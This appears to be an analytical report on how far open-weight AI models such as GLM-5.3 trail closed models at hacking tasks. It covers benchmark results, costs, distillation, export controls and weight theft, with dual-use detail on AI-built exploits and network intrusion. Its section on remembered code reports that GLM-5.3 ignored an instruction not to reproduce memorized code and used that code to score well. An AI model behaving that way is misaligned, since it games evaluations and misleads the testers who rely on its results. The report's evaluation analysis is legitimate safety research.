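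In Vals's test on two simulated corporate networks, published in November 2026, OpenAI's restricted model met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's open-weight model met 73%, according to Mediafax. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* explains that these percentages are averages over the two scenarios. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21, which implies scores of about 75% and 78% in the easier one, with DeepSeek slightly ahead. Converting the difference in average scores into a lag in months would require finding the earliest closed model that also reached 73%.

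### The price of an attempt

Open models are also cheaper to run than the closed models they match. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 2% as much. AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. Vals found the same pattern in its newer test, where an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

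These price differences hardly matter for an attack on one valuable target. Even the $85 AISI estimated for a long run with Opus is trivial next to the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time. Price matters more to criminals who attack thousands of small targets and expect to fail against most of them, since it determines how many they can afford to try.

Comparing models at equal token counts also understates what a buyer of open models gets, because their prices are low. One long run with Opus costs as much as about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Repeated runs will eventually succeed if the model fails by bad luck, but they won't get it any further if it lacks a skill that step 12 requires, as may be the case when it stalls at the same place in run after run.

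### How the tests can mislead

Test results depend partly on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting the most out of a model. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a human 3.1 hours with a limit of two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours with a limit of ten million. According to the study's own trend, the length of task models could handle doubled every 5.7 months. The higher limit was therefore equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is more than most estimates of open models' entire lag.

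A low token budget distorts the measured lag less than the raw scores, provided that it lowers open and closed models' scores equally. AISI checked this by running its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens each, and the open models still matched the same closed ones. The remaining bias probably favours the closed models. AISI did not tune its setup for open models and says that it likely underestimates them slightly. CAISI switched off the closed models' external safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores, but it did not test any model with its refusal training removed. This omission probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's exploit results, because the model refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals.

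Evaluators also nearly always measure models one at a time, while an attacker has no reason to use only one. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GLM-5.1 on ten simulated break-ins. DeepSeek V4 Pro was weaker, but it approached the problems differently, and using both models increased what open models could do overall. Ten scenarios on a personal blog are weak evidence for the size of the effect.

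The ranges may err in the other direction. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, no security software and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built a path through it. AISI has since built a harder range, Zero Energy, which has security software and no planted path. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported on 2 December that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run, at median costs of $429 and $168 respectively, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy still has no security team, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The reported results are all for OpenAI models, so nobody can yet calculate how far open models trail on hardened networks.

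Tests that are too easy can make open models' lag look shorter than it is, just as they helped make GPT-5.5 look equal to Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that both models were scoring near 100% on AISI's existing evaluations by May. An open model that also scores near 100% will look equal to them, even if it is far behind on harder tasks.

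### Where to start the clock

Restricted access has made closed models' release dates ambiguous. Mythos Preview reached its first partners on 7 April 2026, two months before Anthropic sold a model of that class to the public as Fable 5. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, as Axios reported, with the weights to follow two weeks later. The gap to published weights is about 143 days if measured from first partner access, or about 80 days if measured from the public release of Fable 5.

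Partner access is the right starting point for measuring how much time vetted defenders had. Lbath and colleagues use it when they say GLM-5.3 arrived four months after Mythos Preview. The public release date is better for comparing what ordinary customers can get from open and closed developers, but it has little bearing on attackers in this case, because Fable 5's safeguards were meant to block the work they would want to do. Neither date shows how far Z.ai's engineers trailed Anthropic's, since Anthropic had the model before any partner did.

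The end date depends on a company's decision too. Z.ai's two-week delay lengthened the lag by about a tenth, although the model's capabilities did not change.

### Why the last lag does not predict the next

A lag can be measured only after an open model has caught up. Until then, the time already passed is only a minimum. When AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, Mythos Preview had been with its partners for 107 days, and the best open-weight model the two institutes had tested could not achieve code execution on any ExploitBench task. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 three weeks after this assessment, from which a reader could reasonably have concluded that open models would need many more months to build exploits at that level.

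AISI had warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The models it had matched with GLM-5.2 all predated that jump. GLM-5.3 shows that one open developer could repeat much of it quickly, at least in building exploits, but one case is not enough to establish a rate.

The same lag in months also means a larger gap in ability when the leading models improve faster. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. An open model six months behind can complete tasks about 60% as long as the leader can at the slower rate, but only about 40% as long at the faster rate. The gap in ability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same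 or shrinks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a still faster trend.

Officials still need an estimate to plan with. Help Net Security reported that Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, cited AISI's work in putting the lag at four to six months and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. Four to six months from Astra's release on 3 September 2026 would be January to early March 2027. Haigh's wider window is easier to defend, because none of the measurements behind his figure includes an open model that has caught up with Astra.

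## Testing a newly released open model: the case of GLM-5.3

Between August and October 2026, GLM-5.3's developer, two government institutes, a competitor and a security company published results on what the model can do. Some of their figures seem to contradict each other, mostly because the testers counted different things or compared GLM-5.3 with different other models.

### Z.ai's own figures

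Z.ai announced the model on 14 August with scores on three hacking benchmarks. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, sets them beside the scores of several other models, including these:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved in six hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

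CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* attributes the Fable 5 scores to Mythos 5. This is probably correct for the 78.0% score on ExploitBench, since Fable 5's safeguards block exploit-building.

CyberGym consists of 1,507 known vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects, taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs huge numbers of odd inputs until something crashes. The model gets the source code and a description of the flaw, and must write an input that crashes the program there. This is the proof-of-concept stage of an attack. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that CyberGym does not measure the ability to find vulnerabilities, although CNA described it as a test of identifying and confirming flaws.

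GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points over Mythos 5 amounts to about ten tasks. The standard error of the difference is roughly 1.3 points, so the result doesn't show which model is better. The test also barely separates these two from weaker models. Kimi K3 scored 80.0%, although it had not achieved code execution on any ExploitBench vulnerability when AISI and CAISI tested it in July.

GLM-5.3 clearly trailed Mythos 5 on the other two benchmarks. Its ExploitBench score was more than double its predecessor's but still well below Mythos 5's. ExploitGym gives the model an input that triggers a known flaw, which is where a CyberGym task ends, and the model has to turn it into a working exploit. The targets are ordinary programs, V8, and the core of the Linux operating system. Of the 869 tasks Z.ai used, GLM-5.3 solved 15% within six hours and Mythos 5 solved 28%.

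Z.ai measured those hours in a way that favours fast models. It converted each model's output tokens into time using a typical delivery speed, which was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. Two hours allowed GLM-5.3 up to about 830,000 tokens and Kimi K3 about 290,000. But speed does not explain all of GLM-5.3's lead. Kimi K3 solved 70 tasks in six hours, while GLM-5.3 solved 105 in two, even though Kimi K3 could use slightly more tokens in that time.

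Z.ai also claimed that its systems, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, only 53 findings were public at the time of the announcement, because Z.ai was still notifying the affected projects. Secrecy is normal before a fix exists, but it meant that outsiders could check only about 2% of the findings. Experts had also reviewed and filtered the findings, so the total does not show how much of the work the model did.

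CNA noted that nobody outside Z.ai had verified the benchmark scores at launch. Two months earlier, another Chinese company, 360, had claimed that its flaw-finding system was equivalent to Mythos, also without outside verification.

### Repeating the benchmarks

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It ran four benchmarks, combined the results on the scale it had used for GLM-5.2, and put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the US frontier, according to ilsoftware.it's *Anthropic*. Mythos Preview had just reached its first partners in mid-April, four months before GLM-5.3's announcement. CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking it had examined.

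GLM-5.3's scores on the separate tests vary widely. It solved 40.4% of the tasks on SEC-Bench Pro, 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz, a test named after the Google service. CAISI's ExploitGym figure is lower than both of Z.ai's, which were 12% for two hours and 15% for six. Different tools and limits could explain the gap, and a developer also knows how to set up a test so that its model does well and has a motive to do so.

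Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI), part of the country's Information-technology Promotion Agency, ran ExploitBench and published its results on 30 October. In the first run, GLM-5.3 averaged a misleading 0.61 of 16 points, far below its predecessor's 2.80, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The logs showed that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing to the grading program in 32 of the 41 tasks.

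The institute then changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, including whether it passed earlier reasoning back to the model on the next turn. With the new settings, GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 scored 3.37. Because the institute changed all three settings at once, it could not tell which had affected the scores.

A tester who had stopped after the first run would have understated GLM-5.3's ability more than tenfold, and an attacker with the weights could have adjusted the same settings. Testers tend to check surprisingly high scores closely but may accept low ones, especially reassuring ones.

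The corrected result agrees with the others. Z.ai's 54.4% corresponds to 8.7 points, and CAISI reported about 9.8, although it counted the best of three attempts at each task while Japan AISI normally made one. Two government institutes have therefore roughly confirmed Z.ai's claim about exploit-building, which was the most worrying part of its announcement.

In Japan AISI's tests, GLM-5.3 reached the top level on eight of the 41 vulnerabilities, and on seven of those it could run code of its choice. GLM-5.2 reached the top level on none, and Claude Opus 4.8 on one. However, the institute did not rerun Opus 4.8 with the new settings, so the comparison may understate that model's ability. In a note on 2 October, the institute had concluded that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It tested GLM-5.3 because it doubted that this would remain true,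 and its results four weeks later supported that doubt.

Running all 41 tasks with GLM-5.3 took about 74 hours and would have cost an estimated $679 in fees. That is about $97 for each of the seven vulnerabilities on which the model achieved code execution, including the cost of the failed tasks.

### Counting complete exploits

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) concluded that the model could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could. This conclusion rests partly on the 410 ExploitBench attempts described earlier, of which GLM-5.3 completed 50 and Mythos Preview 56.

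Those counts are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.122 × 0.878 / 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 / 410) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 points

The difference is smaller than its standard error, so the test gives no good reason to rank one model above the other. It does not prove them equal either, because a rough 95% interval runs from GLM-5.3 being three points ahead to its being six points behind, and six points would be a large gap between models that succeed about one time in eight.

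Even that interval is only approximate, because the attempts share 41 vulnerabilities, with ten tries at each, and tries at the same vulnerability tend to succeed or fail together. The test therefore provides much less information about how the models would compare on other vulnerabilities than 410 separate tasks would. But both models faced the same vulnerabilities, which somewhat reduces the effect of chance on the comparison.

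A success rate per attempt also does not show how many different vulnerabilities a model can exploit. Fifty successes could come from exploiting five vulnerabilities on every attempt, or 41 vulnerabilities about once each. The second case would be more useful to an attacker who can retry.

Z.ai had reported a far wider gap on the same benchmark, but it was comparing GLM-5.3 with the stronger model that Anthropic released in June, not with Mythos Preview. It also gave credit for every milestone that a model reached in any of three runs, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits and scored each attempt separately. When CAISI scored Mythos Preview by milestones, it got 57.2%, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. The two companies' results are therefore compatible. GLM-5.3 is roughly level with Mythos Preview and clearly behind the June model.

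Anthropic's second test used 100 tasks chosen at random from an internal benchmark. Each task required a control-flow hijack, which means controlling which instruction the attacked program executes next. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while the other open models succeeded on none. With so few successes, the difference between four and six is almost no evidence of which model is better, and even the difference between four and none could be due to chance. The ExploitBench results are much better evidence that GLM-5.3 surpasses earlier open models.

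Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, it was planning to go public, and its case for restricted access is stronger if unrestricted models look dangerous. But the capability results could also give customers a reason to stop paying for Claude. In Japan AISI's independent test on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 succeeded in seven of 41 single attempts. That is 17%, with a standard error of about six points, which is consistent with Anthropic's 12%. Outside confirmation matters more for Anthropic's finding that simple techniques get past GLM-5.3's safeguards, because that finding suits its interests better.

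### Experts working with the model

Because ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find flaws, Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown vulnerabilities in real software, on isolated machines. Kumari describes one session in which the model found several vulnerabilities in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an exploit that could read any file on the computer of someone who visited a malicious page. The researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and software for internet-facing devices. Epoch AI, which unlike Anthropic is not a rival developer, achieved much the same against Firefox.

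These trials come closer than any benchmark to what a skilled attacker would do. They are also harder to interpret, because the result depends on the people as well as the model. An expert knows which program is worth attacking, notices when the model is making no progress and can tell a real flaw from a plausible but false one. A single success shows only that the expert and the model can succeed together. To measure the model's contribution, a tester would have to count the failed sessions and give the same experts an older model, or none, for the same number of hours.

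In the cheap trial with GLM-5.3-Flash, the model worked for eight hours and needed 20 minutes of human attention, about 4% of that time. Flash has less than half as many parameters as the full model, yet it built an exploit for an ARM computer and got past a defence built into the chip, according to ilsoftware.it. But both flaws it exploited were already public, so the trial does not show that the smaller model can find zero-days.

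### Attacks with many steps

The security company Irregular tested what GLM-5.3 could do once inside a network by giving it 13 simulated attacks to carry out from its CyScenarioBench, which draws on real incidents. The model had to choose a path through a network, complete steps that depended on each other and recover when an approach failed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

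In those three scenarios, the model started from a foothold in one application and reached internal services that outsiders could not see. It built alternative connections when it needed them, coordinated work on several machines, wrote and repaired its own scripts, and extracted the target data. An intruder needs these practical skills inside a company's network, and GLM-5.3 sometimes combined them without help.

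Closed models do this far more consistently. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in an earlier Irregular assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* mentions another closed-model result of 12 out of 12. The scenarios were not identical, so the scores are not directly comparable. But GLM-5.3 completed only a quarter of its scenarios while the closed models completed nearly all of theirs, and that gap is too large to come from the choice of scenarios alone, unless GLM-5.3's were much harder.

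Anthropic's figure of 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 on CyScenarioBench suggests the same. GLM-5.3 never completed ten of the benchmark's 13 scenarios, so its average success rate is at most 23%, and lower if it sometimes failed the other three.

Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3. If GLM-5.3 is now at the start of that progression, it trails closed models in long operations by more than the four months in CAISI's combined estimate. This would fit AISI's results for GLM-5.2, which also trailed by more on the simulated network than on short tasks.

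### Remembered code as a source of error

In a separate test, Irregular inserted vulnerabilities into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. To learn how the model arrived at its answers, the researchers used an AI agent to help review the transcripts. They found that memorized code had contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined.

Popular open-source programs appear many times in training data, so a model may be able to reproduce parts of them. If it has memorized the original version of a file, it can find the planted flaw by comparing that version with the one in the test. It then gives the right answer without working out why the code is dangerous.

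Using remembered code broke no rule in this test, so the 80% figure is not a rate of cheating. In some runs the code gave GLM-5.3 an early clue, while in others it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached, so the figure also does not show that the model would have failed without its memory. Irregular had seen closed models use remembered code too, so the problem affects comparisons with them less than it affects the scores themselves. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, because the code is already in the weights.

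Irregular then explicitly told the model not to output code from memory. GLM-5.3 still repeatedly reproduced code word for word and used it to reach correct answers. The company calls this reward hacking, which means earning a good grade by breaking a rule that the grade was supposed to depend on. A tester who looks only at the answers will miss it. A model that ignores this restriction may also ignore others, which is a further concern for defenders who give such a model access to a live network.

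A related weakness of ExploitBench is that its vulnerabilities are old, so the training data may have included analyses, fixes and even finished exploits for some of them. Japan AISI warned that its results cannot show whether GLM-5.3 worked out its exploits during the test or drew on what it had learned in training.

There is a reason to doubt that memorisation during general training explains the jump. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the gains to post-training. Both models should therefore have memorised much the same public code, yet GLM-5.2 reached the top level on none of the vulnerabilities. Z.ai's post-training could still have included material close to the benchmark. According to Axios, the company trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks in controlled environments.

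How much this matters depends on what the test is for. Someone attacking computers that lack an old update benefits as much from an exploit the model remembers as from one it invents, so the ExploitBench scores need no correction for that purpose. They do need correction when used to estimate how well a model would find zero-days. The expert trials are more informative about that, since the model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported.

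Trials on real software also produce false successes. noze notes that in the work that introduced CyberGym, manual checks reduced 759 raw crashes to nine confirmed zero-days. Several crashes can have the same cause, and others may be known or harmless. A claim to have found thousands of vulnerabilities therefore means little until someone has confirmed and counted the distinct flaws.

### The abilities that have reached open weights

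Open-weight models could already trigger known flaws before GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 added the ability to build exploits for a component as well defended as V8, at about the level that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April. Three testers besides Z.ai found evidence of this ability, including one that had first recorded a near-total failure. The model is unreliable at this, but failed attempts do an attacker little harm when they happen on a private machine.

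Experts, at least, can also use open-weight models to find new flaws in major software and combine them into an attack on a user's files. How far a less skilled person would get is uncertain. A high ExploitBench score alone does not establish that a model makes such attacks possible, because the test runs V8 by itself, as Japan AISI stresses.

GLM-5.3 can carry out a long intrusion without help in some simulated networks, while the best closed models can do so in nearly all of them. In Z.ai's own comparison, GLM-5.3 also still fell short of the model behind Mythos 5 at building exploits. Closed models were still ahead of open-weight models in both abilities when Irregular and Japan AISI published their results on GLM-5.3 at the end of October.

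## How open developers catch up, and what could slow them

An open developer can reach a restricted ability by training its own model further, learning from a closed model's answers, or using stolen weights. It also draws on methods that other laboratories have published. Each route calls for a different countermeasure, and a developer that hits an obstacle on one can often switch to another.

### More training on an existing model

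Developers first train a base model on an enormous amount of text, then teach it to do useful work in a stage called post-training. Post-training relies largely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and training makes successful approaches more likely. This method suits coding because a program can run the code and check whether it passes its tests. It also suits hacking because a program can check whether an exploit took control of its target.

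Z.ai says that all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from the second stage. Axios reported that Z.ai gave the model hacking tasks to practise on, but general coding practice seems to have improved its hacking too. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected.

Kimi K3's scores in the same model card suggest that such practice mattered. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are less than one point apart on two coding tests, Terminal Bench 2.1 and DeepSWE, but GLM-5.3 leads by 22 points on ExploitBench. If the ability to build exploits depended only on coding skill, that gap should have been much smaller. GLM-5.3 leads by only 4.5 points on CyberGym, where a model only has to trigger a flaw, so coding skill may carry over better to that earlier stage. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and one comparison is not conclusive.

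Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. A rule that made developers report or test only newly trained base models would have missed GLM-5.3. Restraining Z.ai might not have been enough, because GLM-5.2's weights were already public and any company with the chips, skills and practice tasks could have continued training the model.

Regulators could also count the computation used in post-training, but it may be small. Suppose a developer has its model make a million attempts at hacking tasks, each a million tokens long, and then trains it on all of them. Generating a token takes roughly a third as much computation as training on one, so generating the attempts and training on them takes as much computation as training on about 1.3 trillion tokens. If the developer trained the base model on 20 trillion tokens, this adds about 7%. The share of chip time would be higher, because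 chips work less efficiently when generating text.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai has not disclosed the model's specific training data, so outsiders cannot do this calculation for GLM-5.3. A threshold low enough to cover such a training run would also cover many companies that adapt models for ordinary work. Testing models again after heavy post-training would burden fewer companies. It would warn defenders but delay a release only if someone had the power to stop it.

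Developers can also buy practice tasks, known as training environments. Lambert's essay *GLM-5.3* describes American data companies selling them to Chinese laboratories, though he is very unsure how large the trade is. The US government could restrict sales of hacking environments without affecting most of this trade. That would probably delay developers only briefly, because a competent developer can build its own environments from old vulnerabilities in public records.

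Lambert also thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If he is right, open developers do some of their catching up after a closed model is finished but before it is released.

### Learning from a closed model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Records of the stronger model's reasoning are especially valuable because they show how it reached an answer. The stronger model can also grade the weaker one's work, and the grades serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones; the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor forbids it.

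In a February post, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had made similar accusations to Congress earlier that month. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* reports that one network of resold access controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its extraction requests with ordinary ones. MiniMax allegedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

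The alleged volumes were much larger by September. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 3.4 million in June and July to Z.ai. Moonshot also allegedly forwarded about 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers to those customers as Kimi's.

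The US government sided with the laboratories. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported a joint warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies named six companies, including Z.ai, and said they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

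China's embassy in Washington called the White House's version of the charge "pure slander" in the spring, PC Gamer reported in *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. When Liu (2026) covered the dispute in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's February accusations.

In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied by joking that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, also quotes experts who objected that officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

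Xian's dates leave out Fable 5's first launch on 9 June, but the model went offline three days later under the export-control order. Moonshot therefore had about 17 days of public access before Kimi K3 came out. That is far too short to train a base model, but a developer can add distilled answers during post-training, the last stage of training. The timing makes it unlikely that Kimi K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5. This timing argument doesn't apply to older Claude models, which Moonshot could have used for much longer.

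### How much distillation explains

The three US agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. Lambert thinks it is not the main factor, and points out that copying answers does not give a developer training environments or the systems to run them at scale. The number of exchanges shows how hard a company tried to copy Claude, but not how much copying improved its model.

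For exploit-building, the evidence fits Lambert's view better. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Z.ai first targeted Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences harder to break and turned to Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 never took full control of V8 in tests by Cheng and colleagues, while GLM-5.3 later did in Japan AISI's tests. A model that only imitated Opus 4.6 would be unlikely to surpass it so clearly. Distilled answers may still have given Z.ai a better starting point for its own reinforcement learning.

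The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak at exploits because Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's classifiers had removed advanced attack work. Kimi K3 would then have learned Claude's coding and general skills without its ability to build exploits. This hypothesis fits the scores, but so does the simpler possibility that Moonshot gave its model little practice at writing exploits. To tell which is right, someone would have to see Moonshot's training data, or train two copies of one base model, one on filtered answers and the other on unfiltered answers, and compare them.

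### Defences against distillation

According to Neowin's *Anthropic accuses China of 'industrial-scale' attempt to steal Claude's abilities*, Anthropic looks for distillation with classifiers and behavioural fingerprinting, which recognises patterns of use typical of data collection. It also shares technical warning signs with other laboratories and cloud companies, and checks education and research accounts more strictly.

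These measures were in place or under way in February, but Anthropic still counted far more exchanges in the summer. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but well over 100 million exchanges evidently got through before Anthropic closed the accounts. Forwarding real customers' requests makes detection even harder, because such traffic lacks the repetitive prompts that exposed earlier campaigns.

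A second defence makes each answer less useful for training. Anthropic shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. For Fable 5, it also had the small model Haiku 4.5 paraphrase the notes Claude writes between tool uses. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic trained base models on records of real use. With the defences on, the trained models gained clearly less at coding and hacking, while the results for biology were mixed. The test suggests that a model can pick up hacking skill this way and that rewriting the text reduces how much it gains, and it is better evidence for both than any count of exchanges.

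The same risk report calls these protections "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to bypass them. Lambert mentions a recent paper on simple ways to extract hidden reasoning, and wonders why American laboratories asked the government for help before fixing the problem. However, Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes only one distillation case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model.

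If Z.ai really had to fall back on Opus 4.6, the defences made it copy from a model about four months older than Fable 5. But they did not delay GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits by anywhere near four months, since Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 nine weeks after Fable 5 first went on sale. Such defences probably delay a developer that relies on copying by weeks or a few months, and one that can train the skill itself by less. They also make work harder for honest customers, because developers who build on Claude see less of why it made a mistake and researchers face more checks before they can study it.

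### Chips for training, improving and serving a model

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began considering licences for an older chip, Nvidia's H200, case by case. Newer chips remained restricted. According to The Decoder, Kratsios alleged in July that Moonshot had access to one of them, the GB300.

In *Red Lines*, a report for the think tank CNAS, Remler (2026) lists access to banned chips among the ways China seeks an advantage in AI. He adds that the US government had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024. If smuggled or rented chips reach the leading Chinese laboratories, the rules constrain those laboratories less than they appear to on paper.

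Chinese chips may fill part of the gap. According to TechBriefly's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026), Z.ai trained GLM-5, the first model in the current series, entirely on Huawei chips. Z.ai's paper, *GLM-5* (2026), says the company adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, and Remler calls the model compatible with Huawei's chips. Neither statement confirms that Z.ai trained the model on Huawei chips, because adapting a finished model to run on a chip is much easier than training it there.

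A chip shortage has its greatest effect on training base models, which requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them for weeks or months. Slower or scattered hardware is more useful in post-training, where much of the work is generating practice attempts, which separate groups of chips can do in parallel. According to Liu, Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips and sees that as a reason to keep the controls.

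A developer needs chips in proportion to how much its customers use the model. In eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), the analyst Robert Lea expects growing use of AI agents to push up Z.ai's running costs and losses. Export controls can make that problem worse, but they do little to limit how many people use a published model for hacking. After the weights are released, other companies supply the chips, including the American hosting services that Lambert usually uses.

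Z.ai took about four months to bring open weights close to Mythos Preview at building exploits while chip export controls were in force, so the controls do not guarantee a long lag. The lag might have been shorter without them, but nobody has measured the difference. The controls are most likely to slow the next base model, because developers need the most chips, and the best ones, to build it. They also reduce chipmakers' sales and deny good hardware to Chinese universities and companies with no interest in hacking. And they give developers like Z.ai a reason to make their software work on Chinese chips, which will weaken the controls over time.

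### Stealing closed weights

Someone who steals a closed model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, without the service's safeguards. The thief could be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group, or an employee acting alone or under pressure. Every cloud company that hosts the model also has to protect its copy.

The size of a model's weights makes them easier to protect from theft. GLM-5.3's weights, for example, take up about 750 gigabytes. A thief could copy that much over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under two hours. If a laboratory capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, the copying would take about a week and be easier to notice.

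Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to use such limits under its ASL-3 security standard, along with a rule that two people must approve access to weights. The company had more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at skilled attackers who do not work for a state, and not at the attackers with the most resources.

Anthropic, OpenAI and the three agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting answers, not of stealing weights. A state that did steal weights would have good reason not to publish them, because that would reveal the theft. It could instead let a domestic developer distil the stolen model in private. The developer would see the model's full reasoning and wouldn't need accounts that could be banned. Outsiders would see only an open model that had improved surprisingly fast.

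It is impossible to measure how much securing model weights delays open developers, but a single theft could end a laboratory's head start at once. The burden falls mostly on the laboratory, through slower internal work and more checks on staff. Outside researchers and customers lose almost nothing, so this measure is easier to justify than hiding models' reasoning or restricting chip sales.

### Published methods and cheaper training

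Access rules cannot withdraw methods that laboratories have already published. The paper *GLM-5* describes reinforcement-learning methods that let a model learn from long and varied tasks without holding up the whole training system until the slowest attempt finishes. These methods suit hacking tasks because hacking attempts vary greatly in length. Z.ai also released the model's weights, so other developers have a model to start from and published methods for improving it.

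In 2019, two graduates used OpenAI's published method to rebuild GPT-2 within six months. American laboratories now reveal much less about their best models. More secrecy might slow rivals somewhat, but Chinese laboratories would keep publishing, and universities would find it harder to check results or study safety.

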